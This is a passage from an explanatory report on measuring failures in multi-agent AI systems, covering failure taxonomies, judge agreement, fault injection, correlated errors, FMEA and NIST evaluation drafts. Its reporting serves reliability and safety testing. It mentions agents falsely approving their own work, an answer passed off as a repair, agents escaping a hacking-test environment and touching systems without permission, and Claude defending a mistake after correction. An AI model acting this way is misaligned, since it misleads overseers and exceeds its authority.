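This shows how often known labels occur, but not whether a new team reading 50 traces would come up with the same ones. As a partial check, people described the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and about 93 percent of those errors fitted one of its fine-grained labels.

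A taxonomy also depends on the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different owners and keep information private. Its taxonomy has no counterpart for three of MAST's modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation), because those modes assume a shared process. Other failures arise only when the agents have separate owners or private information. A company whose agents negotiate with a supplier's agents would therefore miss some failures if it used MAST unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that operators build their first taxonomy from their own system's traces.

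### How far people and judge models agree

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three annotators independently labelled every failure using four categories adapted from MAST and marked the earliest step where something could have been done differently.

All three annotators chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs, and at least two did in 96 percent. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Pairs of annotators agreed on the main category about 90 percent of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.86 if they had used the four categories in the same proportions as the final labels.

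Agreement was much lower on finer questions. Annotators could assign several categories to a run, and all three agreed on the full set of categories, the main category and the step in only 39 percent of runs. They agreed least on repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37, because readers differ about when a sensible retry becomes pointless repetition. A fourth annotator reviewed every run and, in 19 percent of them, chose a complete label that none of the other three had given.

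Judge models are inconsistent too. Pitre and colleagues had 304 debates labelled twice for premature consensus (agreeing too early, without checking), using nearly identical definitions. This was close to a null test because the debates were the same both times, but the two sets of labels matched for only 81 percent of them, and kappa was again 0.62.

*MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for hidden errors in 1,828 runs. Two people who audited some of the model's labels found 21 more errors, but only five were found by both. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models given the same answers and definitions also disagreed about the finer causes of failure.

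### Telling the judge how the agents are connected

Agents may pass work down a line, report to a coordinator, talk as equals or post to a shared message pool. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model labels failures better when it is given the arrangement that produced the trace.

One of their examples shows how it might help. A team was building a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The last exchange looks reasonable by itself, but a judge told that the agents shared a message pool can work out that the tester had access to the request and ignored it.

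The researchers tested two judges on 851 MAST traces. They calculated an F-score for each of the 14 modes and averaged the results:

| Judge model | Trace only | With the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (gpt-mini) | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |

The information doubled the small model's score but barely helped the strong one. Some of the gain may not come from understanding the arrangement, because the prompt also included how often each failure mode had occurred under it in 400 earlier traces. A weak judge could improve just by learning which labels are common. The main practical benefit is lower cost, since the small model with this information scored nearly as well as the strong model without it.

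Even 0.40 is a low score, partly because the average gives rare failure modes as much weight as common ones. The reference labels also came largely from o1, MAST's original judge, so GPT-5.4's score falls where its labels differ from o1's, even if o1's were wrong.

### The same errors in successful runs

MAST's percentages are shares of labels, not failure rates. Wrong checks account for 9 percent of the labels, but this figure does not measure how often agents check their work wrongly or how likely a run is to fail when they do. To measure either, researchers also have to label successful runs.

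Cemri and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 30 runs per framework, and found the same modes in runs that had succeeded. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91 percent of them. The table applies their rates to 1,000 failed and 1,000 successful debates:

| Error | Failed debates with it | Successful debates with it | Share of debates with it that failed |
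|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 350 | 350 | 50% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 380 | 390 | 49% |
| Premature consensus | 710 | 200 | 78% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 600 | 80 | 88% |

Half of all debates in this example fail, so reasoning errors do not distinguish failures from successes. Someone who read only the failed debates would find a reasoning error in more than a third of them and might spend months on the wrong problem.

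The larger gaps are less certain than they look. The prompt for failed debates told the judge model that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. This difference may have led the model to label more errors in the failed debates. Some labels also nearly imply a wrong answer. For example, agents that stick to a wrong interpretation are unlikely to answer correctly, so the high rate of that error among failures partly follows from how the label is defined.

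### Replaying a run from the suspected step

A label identifies a cause only if changing the labelled behaviour would change the result. Rerunning the whole task is a poor test of this, because agents behave differently each time. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks without changing anything, the same failure recurred only 68 percent of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

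They therefore built software that records every response from a model or tool. To test a step, the software restarts the system and feeds it the recorded responses up to that point, stopping if any request differs from the original. The agents then continue live, with an added instruction about what to fix. The earlier steps match the failed run, so differences in them cannot explain a better result.

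An automatic detector chose a suspicious step in each run and supplied advice suited to the type of fault. The researchers compared this with other kinds of repair on all 536 failures:

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |
| Full rerun without advice | 3 | 6.9% |
| Full rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
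| Full rerun with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step, no diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step, no diagnosis | 1 | 1.3% |

The random-step result shows roughly how often a replay succeeds by luck. Targeted advice repaired more than five times as many failures, which is good evidence that the detector often found something that mattered. The experiment cannot show whether the choice of step or the advice made the difference, because the random replays had neither. It also did not test the steps that the human annotators had marked.

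About 80 percent of the failures remained. In those runs the detector may have chosen the wrong step, the advice may not have helped, or the agents may have made another mistake later. A failed repair therefore does not prove that a label was wrong.

A successful rerun does not always prove that the diagnosis was right. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents could not extract the weather records from the web pages, and under two of the full-rerun methods they said they could not answer. In the rerun without advice, they gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The scoring software counted this as a repair, although the system still could not read the records.

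### Whether better models will remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not be enough, because even a group of skilled people can fail if it is badly organised. As evidence, they changed ChatDev's design while keeping the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0 to 34.4 percent, and a new structure with stronger checking raised it to 40.6 percent. The full rise, from 8 successes to 13, could be partly luck, and most of the tasks still failed.

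Pitre and colleagues have stronger evidence that design matters. Letting agents retrieve evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Changing the team structure by going from three agents to seven, adding a supervisor or assigning roles did not significantly reduce failures.

Newer models still make the mistakes on MAST's list. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) labelled runs by three of them and compared how often the agents wrongly approved their own results:

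| Model | Failed runs with a wrong check | Successful runs with a wrong check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The failure has clearly persisted after a change of models, but the table also shows that its frequency varies by model. Among successful runs, wrong checks were more than three times as common with GPT-OSS-120B as with Gemini 3 Flash. *MAESTRO* likewise found that each model had its own pattern of failures.

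Finding the same failure modes in newer systems is weak evidence that better models will not make them rare. Suppose an old model fails in 500 of 1,000 runs and a new one fails in 50 of 1,000, and wrong checks appear in 60 percent of each model's failures. The number of failed runs with a wrong check has still fallen from 300 to 30. To measure the change, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same team design, and count each failure mode per run, including successful runs.

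## Multi-agent failure: injecting faults and measuring shared errors

Reading traces shows how a group of agents failed on past tasks, but a developer deciding whether to build a group, or add a checker to one, needs to predict how reliable the group will be. The obvious way is to multiply the reliabilities of its members. If a task takes ten steps and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task should succeed about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10).

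That is correct only if the steps fail independently. If every step failed on the same 1 percent of tasks, the group would succeed 99 percent of the time. If no two steps failed on the same task, it would succeed exactly 90 percent of the time. For a chain like this one, assuming independence gives nearly the lowest possible success rate, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

For agents that check one another, the error is on the dangerous side. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors will both miss 1 percent if their misses are independent. In general:

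both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 percent of errors (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055), more than five times as many as the developer expected.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured shared failures by changing which models worked together. They gave 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, to pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B) or a model from another company (Gemma 3 12B). Ordinary code scored the results, so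 a judge model's mistakes could not create a correlation between the agents' failures.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Both fail, share of tasks where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 90% |
| Same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 74% |
| Different company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 79% |

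The top row shows both kinds of error. Multiplying would predict that both copies succeed on 38 percent of tasks and both fail on 15 percent. The actual figures were 60 percent and 36 percent.

Using a different model reduced shared failures, but choosing one from another company brought no reliable further benefit. The two mixed pairs did not differ significantly on a measure that does not depend on how often each agent fails. The same-company pair has a lower percentage in the last column because Ministral 8B was weaker and failed alone more often, not because models from the same company share fewer failures.

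Some of the joint failures were errors that the first agent passed on. In a smaller run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the second agent, still Mistral Small, failed on only 6 percent of tasks. That run had a different mix of tasks, but the size of the drop suggests that bad input had caused many of the second agent's failures. Passed-on errors can't explain all the joint failures, though, because copies that never saw each other's output still shared about 84 percent of their failures. The copies also ran at a low temperature, which probably made them more alike.

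Voting among copies therefore reduces failures only slightly. With three independent agents that each fail 39 percent of the time, a majority vote would fail 34 percent of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37 percent for three copies of Mistral Small, barely better than one copy. This estimate is only illustrative, because correlations between pairs do not fully determine how three agents fail together.

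Larger comparisons also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but two related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or underlying design, and between more accurate models. A panel of the best models may therefore be less useful as a check than their individual scores suggest.

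Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Different models sometimes fail on different tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a voting system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model. If the models failed independently, about three joint failures would be expected, but there were none, and the vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by a single model. This is weak evidence of independence because Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances tested and Qwen on three, so they would fail on different substances by chance 4 times in 7.

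### Bounds that do not assume independence

If nothing is known about how failures coincide, the agents' individual failure rates give only a range for the chain's reliability. The upper bound is the reliability of the weakest agent, and the lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or 0 if that is negative. For four agents that each succeed 75 percent of the time, the range is 0 to 75 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

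Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the possible range for how often all agents succeed together by measuring how often each pair does. In one of their examples, three agents each succeed on 60 percent of tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5 percent. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first agent completes 600, and the second and third each complete 465 of those 600. Those two sets of 465 must share at least 330 tasks (465 + 465 − 600). All three agents therefore succeed together on between 33 and 46.5 percent of tasks, whereas multiplying their individual success rates, which assumes they fail independently, would give 21.6 percent.

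For larger groups, a computer searches all the patterns of joint success that fit the measurements and finds the one with the lowest reliability. Each measured rate is given a confidence interval to allow for sampling error. In a test of four copies of a model on 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3 percent of the time. The computed lower bound was 24.6 percent with the rates for single agents and pairs, and 41.2 percent with the rates for groups of three added.

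A developer who can run the whole group should count its successes directly. In this example, counting would give a lower bound of about 50 percent. The method is more useful when the agents have attempted the same tasks but nobody has yet run them as a group. It still requires tasks drawn independently from the same mix as in real use, and the result applies only to the model versions tested.

The researchers warn against filling the gap with a standard statistical model of how failures coincide. They simulated a case where that model was wrong in a way that could not be detected from data on single agents and pairs. The model's lower bound should have been valid in 95 percent of simulations, but it was valid in 36 percent with 250 tasks and only 1 percent with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

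### How to plant a fault

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see what a group of agents does after something goes wrong, which measuring shared failures does not show. Researchers use it because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

In a group of agents, one might find a flight, another book it and a third check the booking. Before injecting a fault, the researcher runs each task several times to learn how often the group fails without one. This is essential because agents often fail tasks they have completed before.

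Next, the researcher changes one thing, such as the travel date in the message to the booking agent. The software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, calls to a model and calls to a tool. It also saves matching traces of the runs with and without the fault.

The researcher then confirms that the fault occurred. In a single-agent study, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the planned fault never occurred in 226 of 1,920 trials, often because the agent did not call the affected tool. Counting those trials would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

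Finally, the tester records how many later steps used the wrong date, whether any agent noticed, and whether the group booked the right flight. If the group succeeds in 80 percent of normal runs and 50 percent of runs with the fault, the fault lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points.

Planted faults can also test software that diagnoses failures, because the researcher knows the cause of each failure and does not have to rely on annotators' judgement. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces for this purpose, covering ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems.

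### Faults that agents notice and faults they miss

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted five of MAST's failure modes in a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which used the result of an earlier one. They then presented the same calculation as a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each version 30 times per fault:

| Planted fault | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan |
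|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| Unclear instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong information in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, Claude did the calculation without it. Retrying did not help with the last three faults because they persisted on every attempt. With 30 runs, a score of zero is still consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 10 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 did recover from 10 percent of the conflicting results.

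The researchers also measured how far faults spread. Leaving out tool failures, a fault at the start of a three-step chain corrupted an average of 0.9 later steps, compared with 4.7 in a seven-step chain. Much of this spread follows from the design, since a wrong number makes every calculation that uses it wrong. A more serious limit is that a single Claude agent did all the steps, with the faults written into its prompts, so the experiment shows how a model handles bad input but doesn't test how several agents pass it on.

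Other tests use real groups of agents. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted faults in three existing multi-agent systems. AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, intercepts a model's reply before the agent receives it. The tool can replace the reply with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30 percent of its length, garble it or change its format. The fault can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls or at random.

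With these and some combined faults, the tool has 65 settings. The researchers tested them on five systems, four of which had several agents. This table gives the average fall in success on a set of programming problems, in percentage points:

| System | Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
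| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The pipeline was the most fragile system with all four models, but EvoMAC was the least fragile with Claude and the second most fragile with the other three. This contradicts the developers' statement that the systems rank in the same order with every model. The results also don't establish the developers' conclusion that the arrangement determines robustness, because they tested only one system of each kind, and MapCoder may have had worse prompts or retry rules.

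AgentChaos and OrchestraBench both report that obvious faults do less damage than hidden ones. Agents usually retried after a server error or timeout, but a reply that had been cut short could pass for a finished one. This fault did the most harm and was the hardest to diagnose, with only 4.3 percent of cases identified correctly.

### Chains, hubs and groups of equals

In a chain of agents, details can be lost at every handoff. If each of five handoffs preserves a customer's seat request 95 percent of the time, given that it survived the earlier ones, the request reaches the end 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, of the time. The rates can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier handoffs succeeding.

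*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that used search tools directly with models that delegated the work to other agents. Delegation gave no consistent improvement. On questions about events after the coordinating model's training, delegating could make accuracy much worse, while the same model did much better with direct access to the tools. The agents distorted queries as they passed them on and lost what they had found. *OrchBench* (2026) likewise found, in a simulation, that keeping information across dependent tasks mattered more than the number of agents.

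In a hub, one coordinator sends work to the others and combines their results. It can catch a worker's mistake, but its own mistakes can reach everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors like an infection, in which a small error initially grows if:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all talk to one another, ρ is 4, so δ has to be more than four times β. In the paper's experiments, errors soon reached nearly every agent in hubs and highly connected groups, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups.

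Agents that talk as equals have no single point of failure, but they can settle on the same wrong answer. Many of the debating agents that Pitre and colleagues studied did so. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they may all start with the same mistake and so have no disagreement to debate.

### What Google's error factors measure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google, compared five arrangements on six benchmarks, with the same computing budget for each. The last column here is calculated from the success rates:

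| Arrangement | Success rate | Error amplification in traces | Failed tasks, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hub | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hub plus direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the traces. It can't mean that separate agents fail 17 times as many tasks, because one agent already failed 53 percent of them. According to the paper, failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the system.

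The separate agents did badly partly because the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, which left no way to correct an error. We can therefore infer little from this result about groups that vote.

Groups did about as well as one agent on average across all the tests, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, a hub raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every group did worse than one agent, succeeding between 17.0 and 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent.

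### Why another review may not help

Developers often respond to errors by adding another reviewer. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, explain when this can't work. They divide a planner's chance of failure into two parts:

chance of failure = V + e

V is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve with the information available, and e is the extra failure caused by using that information badly. A reviewer who reads the same reports can reduce e but not V. Reducing V requires new information, for example from another look at the original records.

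For example, a planner might learn from a report that exactly one of four outside providers is free, but not which one. If all four are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong 75 percent of the time, so V is 0.75. A planner that wrongly gives up fails 100 percent of the time. A reviewer could reduce that to 75 percent by making it guess, but further discussion could not reduce it any more. Checking one provider's record would raise the best possible success rate from 25 to 50 percent, and checking three would make success certain.

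The argument assumes that reports are accurate and that the records do not change while the agents plan. It also describes the best possible use of information, which real agents rarely achieve. When e is large, a second reading may be worthwhile. A reviewer can also add information by running the code or opening the cited source.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the argument. They gave Claude permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67 percent of the faults that did not involve a failed tool when they also gave it the correct earlier value, and from 8 percent when they did not.

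### What planted faults leave out

A fault's contribution to the failure rate depends on how often it occurs and how often it makes a task fail. Suppose timeouts affect 2,000 of every 100,000 tasks and ruin 5 percent of those, while shortened replies affect 50 tasks and ruin 80 percent. Timeouts then cause 100 failures and shortened replies cause 40, although shortened replies would appear far more harmful in an injection test. If shortened replies affected 500 tasks, they would cause 400 failures.

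Researchers rarely know these frequencies. AgentChaos's averages give all 65 settings equal weight, so a fall of 49 points does not mean that MapCoder will fail on an extra 49 percent of tasks in real use. Injected faults show how a group of agents can fail and whether a repair works, but a company that wants a failure rate has to count how often each fault occurs in its own system.

It would also have to count how often faults occur together. Most of these experiments inject one fault at a time, but an outage at a model provider could affect every agent that uses the model. That includes the agent meant to catch the others' mistakes.

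## From a list of failures to a test plan

A company that runs its own AI system usually starts with a list of worries rather than one well-defined failure to measure. It has to decide which worries to test, how to test them and what results would make it act.

Engineers have a standard method for this called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military developed in the late 1940s. A team goes through a system part by part. For each way a part could fail, called a failure mode, the team writes down the likely cause, the effect and how anyone would notice. In the traditional version, the team also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

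The product can mislead because a rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, the same as a constant but trivial one (2 × 10 × 3). The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 10 does not mean harm five times as bad as a severity of 2. The method is more useful for making sure that every worry on the list has an identified cause and a way to detect it.

### Four levels of failure

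Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by sorting failures into four levels. The examples here are for an airline's customer-service assistant:

| Level | What fails | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or a tool | States a refund rule that does not exist | Check statements against sources |
| Operational loop | The assistant's checks and stopping rules | Retries a refund until it has paid twice | Undo the extra payment, refer the case to staff |
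| Conduct | Staying within its authority | Pays without checking the customer's identity | Separate software that approves each payment |
| Network and governance | Links between agents, and oversight | One agent drops the travel date when handing over | Independent verification |

Pan and colleagues then list twelve failure modes, with causes, signals and controls for each. Unsafe actions, for example, can come from ambiguous instructions or excessive permissions. The signals include attempts to make destructive changes, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. They advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior employee's, but to give it as little authority as they would give untrusted software.

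The list is a good start, but it has no column for severity and no thresholds. For example, it counts a "spike" in tool errors as a warning sign, but the company has to decide how large a spike matters. None of the twelve failure modes covers unequal treatment of different groups, which New York's hiring law was written to detect. Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents includes worse service for some users than for others. A company that relied on one published list could therefore leave out a category of failure.

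### One worry, from complaint to threshold

Suppose the airline worries that its assistant will pay the wrong refunds. One row of its analysis might look like this:

| Item | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The refund differs from what the policy allows (including a wrong refusal), or the assistant skips the identity check |
| Likely cause | Ambiguous policy, permission to pay any amount |
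| Signal | Staff recalculate a random sample of refunds |
| Exposure | Refund requests that the assistant decides |
| Measured quantity | Wrong decisions ÷ requests decided |
| Threshold for release | No more than 4 errors in 1,000 test requests |
| Threshold in service | 7 errors in a weekly sample of 400, or any unauthorised payment above $1,000 |
| Control | Separate software limits payments, and a person approves larger ones |

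The release threshold assumes that the airline's staff get 1 percent of refunds wrong and that it wants good evidence that the assistant does better. With 4 errors in 1,000 requests, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 0.9 percent. A run of 300 requests without an error would also rule out a rate above 1 percent, and would cost less, but it would reject many good assistants:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 | Chance of 4 or fewer in 1,000 |
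|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

An assistant that made half as many errors as the staff would usually fail even the larger test. An airline that considered such an assistant good enough would need more test requests.

The weekly threshold has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting real problems. If the assistant normally gets 0.5 percent of refunds wrong, a weekly sample of 400 will contain two errors on average, and an alarm set at seven errors will go off falsely in about one year out of five. If the error rate rose to 2 percent, the alarm would have about a 69 percent chance of going off in the first week and a 90 percent chance within two weeks.

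An error rate doesn't measure the size of each error, so the row also has a threshold for a single large payment. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with severity, from extra logging to pausing the assistant or cutting it off from other systems.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, has drafted a more general method. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to design custom assessments for any kind of AI. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework starts from what the organisation wants to achieve and find out, rather than from what could go wrong, as FMEA does.

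*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the framework's four stages. In the "articulate and organize" stage, the airline would state the decision it faces, such as whether to let the assistant pay refunds below $500 without review. This narrows the work, because the assistant's skill at rebooking flights doesn't affect that decision.

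In "define and construct", the airline would write the definition of failure and design the tests. The draft divides an assessment into "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts being measured. One event might be a set of simulated refund requests, and another might be a month in which staff approve every payment. A tool might be the form on which staff record errors, and the resulting data would go into a block on refund accuracy.

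"Apply and measure" means running the tests. In "synthesize and interrogate", the airline would decide what the results justify. Suppose the assistant made three errors in 1,000 requests, which meets the release threshold, but all three were among the 50 requests about group bookings. Its error rate on group bookings is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 17 percent. The airline could release the assistant for individual bookings and keep staff on group ones. Because it noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, it should check whether the pattern holds on new group bookings.

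The draft leaves the hardest choices to the user, including the objective, the measures and the acceptable error rate. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers this a strength, because companies tend to turn any fixed list of tests into a form to complete. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Before relying on an assessment, he would ask what the company wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it did not test.

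With this flexibility, two airlines could both complete the process and produce results that nobody can compare, and a vendor could choose objectives that its product was sure to meet. New York's hiring audits have the opposite problem, because everyone has to use the same formula even where it misses the bias that matters.

NIST published the framework as an initial public draft on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 6. It asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the framework handles badly. The AI industry had already raised one such gap in 2025, when NIST outlined a separate testing standard that NIST said was not planned to prescribe methods either. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. The same objection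 applies to TEVV-Athlon, which is meant to cover everything from simple statistical models to agents.

### What NIST advises on benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a narrower draft in January 2026. Its voluntary advice covers how to choose benchmarks that fit an objective, how to run them, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST promised guidelines for other kinds of test, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened one of these for comment in November. (The agency now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

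Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers including Rabanser and Kapoor, supports the benchmark draft but objects that it treats repeated runs as an optional setting. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also recommend stating, with any claim about an agent, whether a person will check its work. These proposals would promote the group's own metrics, but the case for repeated runs does not depend on those metrics.

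A third document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), deals with uncertainty and explains how to analyse benchmark results. According to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026), the report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The airline needs to know the generalised accuracy, because its customers' questions will differ from those in the test.

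The two figures have different margins of error. Suppose a test has n questions and puts each one to the assistant k times. Let B be the variance in success rates between questions, and W the average variance between runs of the same question. Then:

variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (n × k)

variance of generalised accuracy = B / n + W / (n × k)

If the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. With B at 0.10 and W at 0.06, the standard errors in percentage points are:

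| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, once each | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 50 questions, 20 times each | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The last two tests both require 1,000 answers, but the one with 50 questions leaves more than three times as much uncertainty about what customers will experience. Repeating a question shows whether the assistant answers it consistently, but finding out whether it can handle other requests requires new questions.

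Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each AI model. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This advantage depends on choosing the right statistical model and on having test questions that resemble a random sample of real ones. Few of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had such questions.

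### Choosing a test that matches the worry

If the airline buys a ready-made test with "reliability" or "hallucination" in its name, it should read the test items and scoring rules before trusting the label. Many benchmark papers in the same review offered no evidence of validity.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), which maps the traditions of AI testing, helps explain the weakness. Researchers in the TEVV tradition often define formally what they measure, but their work is among the least common in recent AI venues. Their approach also requires understanding in detail how a system works, and people often lack that understanding for general-purpose models.

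Official guidance does not always help with this step. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. An evaluator could follow such guidance carefully and still measure the wrong thing.

### One event in several categories

A single event can belong in several rows of the analysis. In an example from Pan and colleagues, AI agents reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The agents found a way out of the test environment (a technical failure), carried on past their limits (an operational failure) and affected systems they had no permission to touch (a conduct failure). The people running the test had also supervised it poorly (a governance failure).

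Adding up the rows would count this one incident four times. The airline should therefore count each incident once and attach as many labels as it needs. It should also keep causes separate from results. If an outdated document leads the assistant to state a false rule and then pay a wrong refund, the drift, hallucination and wrong-payment labels all describe the same case. Replacing the document would reduce all three counts, and a manager who saw only the totals might think three separate problems had been fixed.

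Finer categories do not necessarily solve this. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) divides "hallucination" into six faults, including invented details that fill a gap in the model's knowledge and false confirmation when a user asks the model to check its work. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More source material may help with invented details, but false confirmation requires an independent check. However, one wrong answer could show both faults.

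### Failures that appear only over months

Beyer's taxonomy came from more than 660 hours of legal research with Claude across more than 80 sessions. Beyer reports that three of its 22 patterns appear only in long collaborations, so one-off tests miss them. In one of these, the model follows instructions from early in the work less and less as the work goes on. In another, the model defends a mistake after the user has pointed it out. Claude once saved a file in the wrong folder and, when corrected, argued that the folder was the right one.

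This is weak evidence of how common such faults are, since it comes from one project and one user, who wrote the taxonomy with Claude's help. The claim that short tests can miss failures in long use is better supported. For example, Claude Code's memory bug of spring 2026 appeared only in resumed sessions.

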